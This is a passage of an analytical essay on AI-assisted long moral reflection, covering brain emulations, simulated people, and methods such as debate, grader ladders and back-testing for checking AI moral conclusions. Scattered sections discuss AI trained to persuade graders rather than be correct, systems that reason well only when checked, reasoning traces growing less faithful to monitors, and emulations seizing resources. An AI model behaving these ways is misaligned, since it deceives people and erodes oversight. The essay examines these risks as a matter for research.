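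*Formalizing Value Extrapolation* includes the objection that *H*, the emulated human, might not stay sane. Suppose someone kidnapped you, put you in a box and told you to spend the rest of your life deciding whether to cure Brad of cancer. You might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years and finally give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that *H* would have unlimited computing power and would probably begin by making its surroundings very pleasant and finding some company.

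That answers the complaint about the box but creates other problems. Someone who can have anything may never do the work, and the commenter imagined the decline starting with one attractive companion. Early choices about the surroundings could also influence every later choice. Another commenter thought a single person could not create and organise a society of emulations and keep everyone's values intact while guarding against changes in their own values. A real project could reduce these risks by starting with an established group of friends and colleagues and letting them take holidays. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* compares an emulation with a human locked in a chamber where time runs fast, and argues that most of the human's disadvantages would not apply to the emulation or could be eased.

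Even a contented emulation may decline mentally with age. Hanson thinks brains become less flexible with experience, like other complex systems that adapt to particular conditions. He expects emulations to be most productive at a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries, after which they can no longer compete with younger ones. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would finish a working life of 300 subjective years in less than four months. These ages are guesses, since nobody has lived past about 120 and nobody knows how much human mental ageing comes from worn-out cells, which an emulation would not have.

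A thousand-year reflection would then need several sets of deliberators. The simplest way to supply them would be to restart the original scans and give them their predecessors' notes. The new copies would be flexible again, but would have to relearn whatever the notes left out. They would also have grown up in the same decades as the copies they replaced, so restarting the scans would never bring in a generation with a different childhood.

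### Drifting away from the people outside

In one calendar year at a speedup of 1,000, the nurse's emulation would live through a thousand years, and by the end it might no longer share many of the concerns of the nurse's family. Reflection is supposed to produce some of that change. If an emulated Aristotle came to oppose slavery after two centuries of thought, his values would have drifted from those of the man who was scanned, but most people today would call that an improvement.

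A project could partly test an emulated mind's changes by waking an unused copy of the original every subjective century. The copy could question its successor and say whether it approved of what the successor had become. If the copy could follow and accept each step, that would be some evidence of learning. But a copy of the original Aristotle might have vetoed his successor's change of view about slavery, so disapproval may reveal either a mistake in the reflection or a limitation of the copy.

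Fast emulations could also go through many risky periods before anyone outside responded. Econlib (2016) published a version of this objection to Hanson's expectation that emulations would leave humans in comfortable retirement. Even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humans' property, the chance in each human year would be around 40 per cent, which implies about a hundred generations a year. Hanson replied that he had never claimed humans would be safe beyond the year or two his book covers. At the same risk per generation, the chance over a thousand-year reflection with forty generations would be 18 per cent, whether the danger was that emulations would seize property or that they would abandon the values of the people they were supposed to represent.

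### A world that looks frozen

To someone thinking 1,000 times faster than a human, one second in the outside world feels like almost 17 minutes. A spoken sentence takes over an hour, and a reply to an email that comes the next day takes 2.7 years. At a million times human speed, one second feels like more than eleven days. Hanson calculates that a robotic body that felt natural to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would be about two millimetres tall, so handling an ordinary book would be awkward.

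When two emulations run at different speeds, the slower one can move to faster hardware for a conversation. Biological people can't, so an emulation has to slow down to talk to them. Each hour of conversation puts it about six weeks behind its colleagues. A deliberator could therefore follow the whole argument only if it hardly ever spoke to the public.

Fast emulations also have to be close to one another to interact naturally. At 1,000 times human speed, they would notice signal delays in virtual reality if they were more than about 15 kilometres apart. At one million times human speed, the limit would be about 15 metres. A project at the lower speed could fit inside a city, but deliberators in Lagos, Delhi and São Paulo would have to send each other messages instead of conversing naturally.

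Written correspondence works well enough for philosophy, and a few thousand emulations could have a full social life among themselves. The harder problem is that they would hear little from outside. They might wait longer to learn how people had reacted to a proposal than they had spent developing it.

### Restarting an inconvenient copy

An emulation's owner could restore it to an earlier saved copy. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford archive copies at least every five subjective minutes. In his account, owners might revert a depressed or lovesick emulation to a version from before the trouble began instead of trying to cure it. He also assumes that people will find around a thousand useful "tweaks", small changes to how an emulated mind works.

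Both techniques would be dangerous in moral reflection because distress can be a sign that someone has understood something. A deliberator might become miserable after realising how much suffering an ordinary practice caused. A supervisor who restored an earlier, cheerful version of the deliberator could erase that realisation, perhaps without learning what it was.

Restarting can also produce almost any answer a sponsor wants. Suppose a deliberator has an even chance of accepting an unwelcome argument, depending on small accidents. If the supervisor restarts it after each acceptance, up to a limit of ten attempts, the chance of getting a rejection is 1,023 in 1,024. The final transcript would show only a sincere person considering the argument and rejecting it. The restarts would be visible only in a record of the deleted attempts.

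The deliberators might adjust their behaviour too. Hanson expects emulations to suspect that any unusual experience is a simulation designed to test their loyalty, and therefore to be especially loyal in unusual situations. Moral reflection is supposed to lead to unfamiliar conclusions, so a deliberator who reaches one might suspect a test and keep the conclusion private. A project could disclose every restart and let each deliberator veto being edited or copied, but the veto gives little protection if the owner can keep restarting the same person until they agree.

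### What the copies are owed

If consciousness depends on the right kind of computation, as is widely held, a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and could suffer as the original person could. In a 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation, the philosopher and neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed that, when in doubt, researchers should assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the brain it copies, and treat it accordingly. He suggested, for example, that they could give emulated animals perfect virtual painkillers without side effects.

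Such a precaution would make many convenient uses of emulations hard to defend. Hanson's emulations constantly make temporary copies that work on a task for a few hours and then end. He expects them to see this as choosing not to remember an afternoon, which is plausible when another copy of the same person carries on with nearly the same memories. A deliberator who has spent 200 subjective years developing a view and making friends loses far more if someone deletes them.

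Pausing an emulation seems less serious than deleting it, since a paused emulation notices nothing and can continue later. But everyone the emulation knew may be gone by the time it resumes, and if nobody ever restarts it, the pause has the same effect as deletion.

Deleting retired deliberators would rarely be necessary to save money. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so one that had worked at 1,000 times human speed and retired to a thousandth of human speed would need about a millionth of the computing power. Storing its memories would add some cost even at the slowest speeds. Slow retirement would also expose the emulation to outside events, because each subjective year would last a thousand calendar years, and the emulation would survive that long only if the surrounding civilisation did.

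If the deliberators have moral status, they also have an interest in the outcome. They might reasonably decide that emulations deserve a large share of the world's resources, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether this conclusion came from good moral reasoning or from self-interest. It is also unclear whether people would consent to such representatives. Christiano's hypothetical *H* seems to avoid creating deliberators with interests of their own, because nobody runs it. However, an AI that predicted *H* in enough detail might have to reproduce so much of *H*'s thinking that the prediction was itself a mind.

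### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has emulated a mouse, let alone a human. The first step is a *connectome*, a map of a brain's neurons and their connections. Biologists published one for a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2025 researchers extended this to a fly's whole central nervous system, with about 160,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 500,000 times as many as the fly.

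In mammals, researchers have mapped only pieces of the brain. The MICrONS project's map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025, contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A 2024 map of a similar piece of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole human brain, which is about 1.2 million times larger, would produce well over a million petabytes. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain with existing methods would cost billions of dollars, much of it for people to correct errors in the software's tracing. Better AI should reduce that cost considerably.

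A map leaves out much of how each neuron behaves and how connections change, so it is not yet an emulation. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated most of the fly brain using the FlyWire map and a very simple model of a neuron. When they activated the simulated taste neurons for sugar, the model correctly predicted which neurons would drive feeding. But the strength of its connections was fixed, so it could not learn, and a deliberator would have to form new memories for centuries.

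The computing power required is also very uncertain. A 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it at different levels of detail. The last two columns assume chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is typical of recent AI chips, and ignore the time needed to move data between them.

| Detail of the emulation | Operations per second at human speed | Chips at human speed | Chips at a factor of 1,000 |
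|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified neurons that fire or stay silent | 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,000 | 1 million |
| The electrical behaviour of different parts of each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 million | 10 billion |

If the simpler model is good enough, a rich company could already afford the hardware for one fast deliberator. If the detailed model is necessary, emulated deliberators will stay out of reach for a long time.

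In 2016 Hanson guessed that emulations would arrive within roughly a century, before other kinds of AI were halfway to human abilities. That order now looks wrong, since AI systems have proved famous theorems while emulation has progressed only as far as the fly. So emulations will probably not be the first fast reasoners. If they arrive soon, it will be because AI did much of the research, and by then people may already have had to make some of the decisions the emulations were meant to inform.

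### Language models that answer as particular people

A language model can imitate a person for a few dollars. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions from the General Social Survey as that person would. The model's answers matched the person's 69 per cent of the time. Participants repeated only 81 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, so the model reproduced their answers about 85 per cent as well as they did themselves. Models given only a person's age, sex, race and political views reached about 71 per cent on the same measure.

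That result was impressive for a 2024 model, but later tests have produced weaker results. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people who had already answered hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's, and the detailed personal data hardly improved predictions of exactly what a given person would say. One likely reason for the gap is that many survey questions are easy to predict from a person's other opinions, while the new studies asked about less familiar situations. Stronger models may do better, but neither study tested anything like a long reflection.

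Predicting someone's view after long reflection is much harder than predicting their survey answers. Survey predictions can be checked against the real person's answers, but nobody has ever reflected for a thousand years, so there is nothing to check the simulation against. Small errors would also accumulate. If a simulated person made the same choice as the real one 95 per cent of the time, the chance of matching fifty choices in a row would be 8 per cent. Some differences would cancel out, but others would lead the simulation to read different books and take different advice than the real person would.

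The model also has to fill in whatever the interview left out, and it will tend to use what is typical of people like the participant or of its training. Over a long simulated reflection, more and more of the thinking would come from the model. A thousand simulated people might then converge on one moral view because the same model simulated them all.

Researchers could test a modest version of the idea with long-running panel surveys. They could give a model everything a woman told interviewers at 30 and have it predict her views at 50, making sure it had seen no data from the years in between. Success would be the first evidence that such predictions work over decades of an ordinary life. Christiano's AI would have to make them over far longer periods, for a person with unlimited computing power whose life was unlike anyone's so far.

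## How the conclusions could be checked

Mathematicians can now check a conclusion before anyone understands why it is true. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He made it with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It has no version for human readers, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Users of Lean certified it within a day.

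Twelve days later Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional complex space maps at least one line into itself. The problem is whether something similar holds in infinite dimensions, and Claude constructed a transformation for which it doesn't. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof from scratch and ran it through three separate proof checkers. It also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces, as in the original problem. This mattered because mathematicians had long known of counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces.

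*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, sets out four questions that the people who certified the proof asked. Moral conclusions raise similar questions, but a computer could check the answers to only some of them.

| Question about the Riemann proof | How people answered it | Counterpart for a moral conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement | Does the AI's question match what people want to know? They may disagree about what that is |
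| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | Is the argument complete? A computer can check this if someone writes the argument out formally |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent tools compared them | Does the argument support this conclusion and not a similar one? A computer can check this too |
| Does every step follow from the accepted axioms? | Several independent checkers tested the proof | Are the premises true? Moral philosophers have no accepted axioms |

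Formal proof can still help a little in ethics. In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy a certain set of conditions, each of which looks reasonable. A proof checker could confirm his theorem, and AI could find many more like it. But these theorems only show that people have to give up at least one of the conditions, not which one is false.

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators were then notoriously bad at. Good training examples were scarce for both. But anyone can spot a hand with six fingers, and developers can photograph more hands, whereas people can't easily produce more good examples of philosophy or recognise how well an AI is doing it. He therefore expected AI to get better at drawing hands long before it became reliable at philosophy, and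 image generators did soon improve a lot at hands.

A commenter replied that people would notice if AI were bad at philosophy and wouldn't give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. They also thought philosophy was one case of a general problem, since economic policies can look good and turn out badly. Wei Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. The comparison with mathematicians assumes the disputed point that bad philosophy is as easy to detect as bad mathematics.

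### Philosophers who grade AI, and AI that grades its successors

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on how well they reason, without marking them down for conclusions the graders reject. Developers use the grades to train better systems. Once these systems surpass the philosophers, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that.

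This works only if a grader can recognise better philosophy than it can produce. People often can. For example, many readers can tell that Derek Parfit was an outstanding moral philosopher, although they could not have written his books. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike gives examples from other fields. Spectators can tell which athlete is winning without being able to compete, and customers can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He adds that there are exceptions.

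The rule that judging something is easier than producing it may have more exceptions for AI systems than for people. In an update to his post, Wei Dai asked several leading models of 2025 to count the fingers in a picture of hands that had eight in total. Three answered ten and one answered twelve, although image generators could by then draw hands quite well. Today's models are far better, but the example shows that progress in producing something doesn't guarantee equal progress in judging it.

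*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one in four games. When the stronger AI had a 400-point advantage on the Elo scale, which in chess means an expected score of about 91 per cent, supervision succeeded 52 per cent of the time in a debate game. It succeeded only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the other three games, one of which involved finding flaws hidden in computer code. If each generation of AI graders chose the next, the gaps between generations could be smaller, but more generations would be needed. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance of choosing a sounder successor, the chance of ten correct choices in a row is about 60 per cent. Later graders might correct an earlier mistake, or they might keep it because they have learned to see it as good philosophy.

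The ladder could also lead to more than one moral theory. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case more skill would not make them agree. He thinks it more likely that enough skill reveals which moral theories are true, much as enough competence in biology reveals that evolution happened. But biologists could check the theory of evolution against fossils and living species, while the graders would have only arguments and their own intuitions. Even professional philosophers' intuitions vary with the order in which they read the cases.

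Graders would also find it hard to ignore an AI's conclusions when judging its reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog allows them to treat a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, as a sign of bad reasoning. The rule is sensible for the shape of the Earth, but a panel of philosophers in ancient Athens might have used it to mark down an AI for concluding that slaves should be freed, and a panel today might mark one down for conclusions that future generations will find obvious.

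### Training AI to persuade its graders

Training AI to do philosophy may make the problem worse. If graders can't reliably tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, training on their grades rewards both, and persuasion may be easier to learn. The AI would then be better at convincing people of false moral views, and they would be less likely to notice if its aims differed from theirs. Wei Dai lists this among the likely results of neglecting philosophy, since people don't know how to defend themselves against bad arguments that an AI has optimised to be persuasive.

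In a 2024 experiment using questions with known answers, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a language model on human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge its answers. The training didn't make the model more accurate, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. The researchers could detect this because they had the correct answers. With moral questions, they would see only that approval had risen, which would also happen if the model's answers had improved.

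### Borrowing rules of reasoning from science

Bentham's Bulldog considers a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to be perhaps the most promising. It avoids asking anyone to grade moral philosophy:

1. Developers train several superintelligent systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for forming beliefs. The rules might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they trust intuitions about cases more than general principles, and how much they value simplicity compared with fit to the data.
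2. They test the systems on questions with answers people can check, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They put moral questions to the systems that did best.

The plan assumes that good rules of reasoning work in every field. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that they may not. Success on checkable questions might come mainly from finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might require starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that superintelligent systems would at least lack some common human biases, such as caring too little about the size of a problem because that size is hard to picture.

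The plan could go wrong if the tests reward systems for ignoring intuitions. Human intuitions about physics are poor, especially about very small or very fast things, so a system that largely ignored them might do very well in the tests. But our intuitive reaction to torture may be some of the best evidence we have that torture is wrong, and a system that won because it had learned to discount intuitions would discount that evidence too. More testing wouldn't help, because no number of checkable questions would be enough to establish which system is better at ethics, even though about 6,600 are enough to distinguish one that gets 91 per cent right from one that gets 90 per cent right.

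In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith explains why ethics is harder to check than other subjects that depend mostly on argument. Nobody can yet grade a forecast about the 2030s, but people can grade the same forecaster's shorter-term or older forecasts. Moral judgements can't be graded this way at any time scale. A good forecasting record is therefore strong evidence that the next forecast can be trusted, but much weaker evidence that a moral judgement can.

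Shulman's plan also measures a system's ability to reason well, when its willingness to do so may be what matters. A system could reason well when it expects someone to check its answers and otherwise say whatever serves its purposes. The tests would have to include questions that the testers could check but the system believed nobody could.

### Agreement among systems that started differently

If a ladder, Shulman's plan and several separately built systems all gave the same answer to a moral question, Bentham's Bulldog would take this as evidence that the answer was correct. Where they disagreed, people could withhold their trust. He also suggests combining the views of the best systems to reduce the influence of any one system's peculiarities.

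The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how often the systems would agree on something false. Suppose people give a moral claim an even chance of being true, and the systems would all accept it 90 per cent of the time if it were true. Their agreement raises the claim's probability to 75 per cent if the systems would also all accept it 30 per cent of the time when it was false, and to 97 per cent if they would do so only 3 per cent of the time. Current models often make the same mistakes, so 30 per cent is probably more realistic than 3 per cent for systems that learned from much the same texts.

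A project could make agreement more informative by giving the systems different starting points. One could learn mainly from Buddhist texts, for example, and another from the writings of economists. If both opposed factory farming, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two systems trained on the same websites. But the developers would have to avoid correcting the systems towards a common standard of good behaviour, because that would itself create agreement.

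Agreement is also harder to interpret without moral realism. Carlsmith suspects that teaching AI ethics may be more like raising it in a particular culture than like teaching it science, where any rational beings might reach similar methods. If so, agreement among AI systems could show that they had learned the same culture well. Disagreement would be useful either way, because it would show that the answer depended on how developers built the systems, and people could then try to find out what made the difference.

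### Debate in front of a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposing answers while a human judge decides who wins. The judge doesn't have to know the answer, because each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method assumes that falsehoods are harder to defend than to refute.

Experiments give this assumption some support. In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AIs debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, up from 48.

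In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested AI debate on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people have strong opinions. Human judges were up to 10 percentage points more accurate after hearing two AIs debate than after hearing from one AI adviser. On COVID-19, the gain was about 15 points for judges who already held mainstream beliefs, but only about 5 for sceptics. The judges' prior beliefs therefore influenced how much debate helped them, even on questions with known answers.

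A dishonest debater can also present an argument with so many steps that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find where. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) with a method in which one AI breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that honesty can be a winning strategy under certain conditions. One condition is that the argument is stable, meaning that very small errors in the estimates don't change its conclusion.

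Some moral arguments fail this condition. In the earlier case of a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, a critical-level view implies that creating them adds 100 billion units of value if the threshold is 0.9 and subtracts 100 billion if it is 1.1. A debate about whether to create them would depend on a small difference in a number that nobody knows how to measure.

Moral debates also have no source text to check claims against. In Khan's experiment, debaters could quote the story to support their answers, and a false claim about it could conflict with a passage that the opponent could quote. In ethics, debaters can appeal only to facts, logic and what the judge already finds plausible. Debate could therefore remove factual mistakes and contradictions from a moral argument, which would be valuable. Beyond that, it would mainly favor the position that the particular judge finds hardest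 to resist. Repeating the debate with different judges would test for this, since a conclusion that persuades a Catholic, a Confucian and a utilitarian depends less on any one judge's values.

An AI judge might also count the arguments on each side instead of weighing them. The models in Wang and Koch's experiments often dropped a moral judgement when several copies argued against it, and a judge might have the same weakness. Neither these experiments nor the debate studies tested whether an AI could lead a judge to a moral view that was both unfamiliar and correct, because nobody had a list of correct moral views to test it with.

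### Reflection that starts from old books

History seems to offer such a list. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1700, let it reflect, and see whether it came to oppose slavery. If it did, they might trust the same method to find present-day mistakes. This is *back-testing*, which investors use to test trading strategies on past prices.

The closest project so far is ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues published in 2024 because they worried that AI would entrench the moral blind spots of its time. They collected texts from the 13th to the 21st century and produced 18 models that represent the values of different centuries. AI systems then have to keep up with changing values, predict how those values will change next, and cope with their own behaviour influencing people's values.

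These tasks test whether an AI can follow or anticipate moral change. An AI could do well by extending past trends, without considering any moral arguments. The historical models were also made by training Llama 3, a modern model, further on old texts. Llama 3's original training data already covered the abolition of slavery, so the historical models couldn't show whether someone without that knowledge would have reached the same view.

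Newer models avoid much of this problem. In 2025 researchers in Zurich and Cologne introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Talkie, a larger model from 2026, was trained on English texts from before 1931. Its developers found that it still contained information about some later events, probably because a few texts had the wrong date or a modern introduction. The developers also used a modern AI to grade its answers while training it to hold conversations, and such grading can introduce modern attitudes even without modern facts.

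Old text is also scarce. Leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, hundreds of times as many as Ranke-4B, and far fewer books survive from before 1700 than from before 1913. A model trained on so little text may be too weak to reflect well. Developers could strengthen it with computer-generated mathematics problems, which needn't contain any moral views, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make a model trained on old books good at moral philosophy.

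Even with a perfect model of the past, researchers would have to decide what counts as success. If the test is whether the model comes to agree with us, it also rewards the model for repeating our mistakes. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people it considered unfit, and many educated people approved. Researchers who ran a back-test that year might have chosen the method that led most reliably to eugenics. If people today are wrong about factory farming, the test would penalise a model that started from the books of 1900 and correctly came to condemn it. Carlsmith makes the general point that people can observe how moral opinion changes and where it settles, but whether it settled in the right place is a separate question.

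Researchers could also pass the test by chance if they tried many methods of reflection. If 1,000 methods each guessed at random on five moral questions where opinion has reversed, about 31 would get all five right. There are few major moral reversals in history, and everyone who designs a method already knows how they turned out.

A more modest back-test would grade a model only on the parts of old moral arguments that later evidence has settled. In 1873, for example, the Boston doctor Edward Clarke published a book claiming that higher education damaged women's reproductive health, and opponents of women's colleges used it in their arguments. His evidence was a handful of cases, so a careful reader at the time could have seen that it was weak. Researchers could give a model texts from before 1880 and ask it how strong Clarke's evidence was. If the model repeatedly detected such errors,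 that would show that the method can avoid its sources' prejudices on matters of fact, but not whether it can do so on matters of value.

Back-testing could also reveal path dependence, where a model's conclusions depend on the order in which it reads its sources, without assuming which values are right. If a model of 1700 came to oppose slavery when it read the law books first but to defend slavery when it read the Bible first, its method would be unreliable, whichever answer people preferred.

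### Philosophy that people would endorse

Carlsmith sets a standard that doesn't require moral truths. He wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind humans would endorse on reflection. People learn a concept from familiar cases and then have to extend it to new ones. For example, they may have firm views about how to treat other people but still have to work out whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept, but people can care a great deal that AI extends it the way they would. He acknowledges that people extend concepts differently, so someone still has to decide whose philosophy the AI should follow.

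He separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. A superintelligent AI would almost certainly understand how humans extend their concepts, probably better than humans do. Making sure the AI reasons that way when nobody can evaluate the result is harder.

He nevertheless thinks researchers can make progress now. They can collect examples of excellent human reasoning, especially by people who had to apply a principle to a new situation in practice, and have the best human judges evaluate reasoning they couldn't have produced themselves. They can let AI systems reflect on their values in a contained setting and observe where they end up. They can also study how a model reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) indicates that this last method is becoming more difficult, because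 the reasoning that models write out is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers.

Carlsmith has other reasons for hope. Most philosophical mistakes are not catastrophic, and societies survive many of them. An AI's concept of honesty only has to be good enough for the situations it will meet. People also don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or escape from its developers' control. Developers could therefore first build AI that avoids obvious misbehaviour, then use it to improve the methods for checking harder questions. This is a strong argument for leaving most moral questions open for now. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants a thousand years of moral conclusions within one year, because those conclusions would include the difficult cases.

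In Carlsmith's view, the difficult question of what counts as manipulation can't wait, because people need AI that doesn't manipulate them before they can rely on its help with anything else. They have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and asking them doesn't always settle the question. An AI may know that people will approve of a conclusion if it explains the matter one way and reject it if it uses a different explanation. Even if both explanations are accurate, the AI has to choose one. Every check that ends with a human verdict has this weakness, and the further the AI's reasoning goes beyond what people can follow, the more the verdict depends on the explanation.

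## Whether people could legitimately adopt conclusions they did not reach

Suppose an AI has reached a correct moral conclusion by a chain of reasoning too long for anyone to follow. Each person has to decide whether to believe it on trust, and governments have to decide whether they may impose it on citizens who don't believe it. People who accept the conclusion may also fail to act on it. For example, you might reasonably take a wise friend's word that eating meat is wrong, but a parliament couldn't legitimately ban meat just because your friend said so, and you might keep eating it yourself.

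### Taking a moral claim on trust

Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend with good judgement, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. The example comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, and *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) discusses it. Many philosophers think Eleanor has done something wrong or at least odd, though nobody would object if she had taken her friend's word on whether fish feel pain.

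In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) argues that Eleanor lacks *moral understanding*. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words and work out what to think about a similar case. Eleanor has only her friend's verdict, so she can't tell whether it covers oysters, which may feel nothing. People develop these abilities through practice, and a friend can't pass them on by stating a conclusion. Hills also holds that an action has *moral worth* only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told her to does the right thing, but her action has no moral worth. Still, Hills accepts that people with poor judgement may do better to follow good advice.

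A society that adopted an AI's conclusions without understanding them would have Eleanor's problem with oysters on a large scale, because it would have to ask the AI again about every new case. But refusing to listen wouldn't give people understanding either. A short blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), replies to Hills that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. Eleanor, for example, can stop eating meat today and work out the reasons later.

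Deferring to others on moral questions seems odd, and Sarah McGrath sees this as a puzzle for moral realists. In a passage that Sliwa quotes, she argues that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that it is odd to defer to someone who is no better placed to judge than you are, and that in ethics we rarely meet anyone who is clearly better placed. If that is right, deferring to an AI would stop seeming odd once people had good evidence that it was much better at ethics. That evidence may be hard to get, because the methods for checking moral conclusions are weak.

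Sliwa denies that moral testimony is a special problem. People ask for moral advice all the time. A couple planning a wedding may ask a friend whether it is fair to have the richer parents pay more, because their own interest in the money could bias them. David Enoch defends deference in a 2014 article by pointing to the people our decisions affect. Suppose an adviser is right in 95 out of 100 decisions and you are right in 80. If you use your own judgement, you make fifteen more mistakes, and the people you wrong may not think your moral understanding justifies those mistakes. This seems to me the strongest argument for deference, though it assumes that you know how reliable the adviser is.

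Millions of people could defer to the same AI, which makes its mistakes more dangerous than a friend's. Philosophers disagree about whether an expert's judgement should replace your own reasons or be added to them, and this debate is relevant to *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). Replacing them works well if the expert is nearly always right, because a layperson's own reasoning would mostly introduce errors. But if everyone sets aside their own reasons, nobody may notice when the AI is wrong.

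In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) argues that people cannot hand moral judgement over to AI because AI cannot bear responsibility. On Yang's reading of Aristotle, responsible agents must be able to perceive what matters morally, which requires feelings such as fear and shame. Yang's hope that people will therefore stay involved in moral decisions is optimistic, since officials already blame computer systems for decisions they should have checked.

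For some antirealists, adopting an AI's moral conclusion involves trusting a prediction about yourself. If an AI tells you that you would oppose eating meat after long reflection, believing it is more like trusting a doctor's prognosis than like moral deference. You would still have to decide whether to accept the judgment of the person you would become.

### Why being right may not be enough to rule

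In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He replies to them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a neighbour who knows that a thief is guilty may not lock him in a cellar, though a court may imprison him. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the moral experts are. He also cares about results, and prefers democracy to tossing a coin partly because he expects it to make better decisions.

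John Rawls makes a related demand in *Political Liberalism* (1993). When citizens decide on a constitution or basic rights, they should rely on reasons they can reasonably expect others to accept as free and equal citizens. They may appeal to common sense and uncontroversial science, but not simply to religious authority. An AI's moral verdict looks more like an appeal to religious authority if its reasoning is too long to follow and people disagree about whether to trust it. If the AI can find a short argument from values that citizens already share, they can use that argument regardless of its origin.

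One worry about Rawls's standard is that it could protect old injustices, since slaveholders didn't accept the case for abolition. Rawls can answer that only *reasonable* citizens have to find the reasons acceptable, and people who deny that others are free and equal are not reasonable in his sense. This answer helps less with animals, because someone who recognises every human being as an equal can still reject the case against factory farming. On Rawls's view, it might therefore be a long time before people could legitimately adopt a correct verdict about chickens.

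Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only as a means to good political decisions. Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters already leave most decisions to representatives, that few people object to excluding children from voting, and that no one thinks people who know nothing about cancer should have a say in which treatments researchers develop.

These comparisons support handoff less than they seem to, because voters can dismiss their representatives and children grow up to become voters. Humans who had handed power to an AI would need a way to take it back that still worked when the AI disagreed with them. But when the stakes are very high, it is hard to dismiss the view that results are what matter. If a correct verdict would end the torture of billions of beings, it seems wrong to wait until a majority agrees. Even someone who cares only about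 results should want public support, though, because unpopular laws often fail. For example, the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933.

### Votes for digital minds

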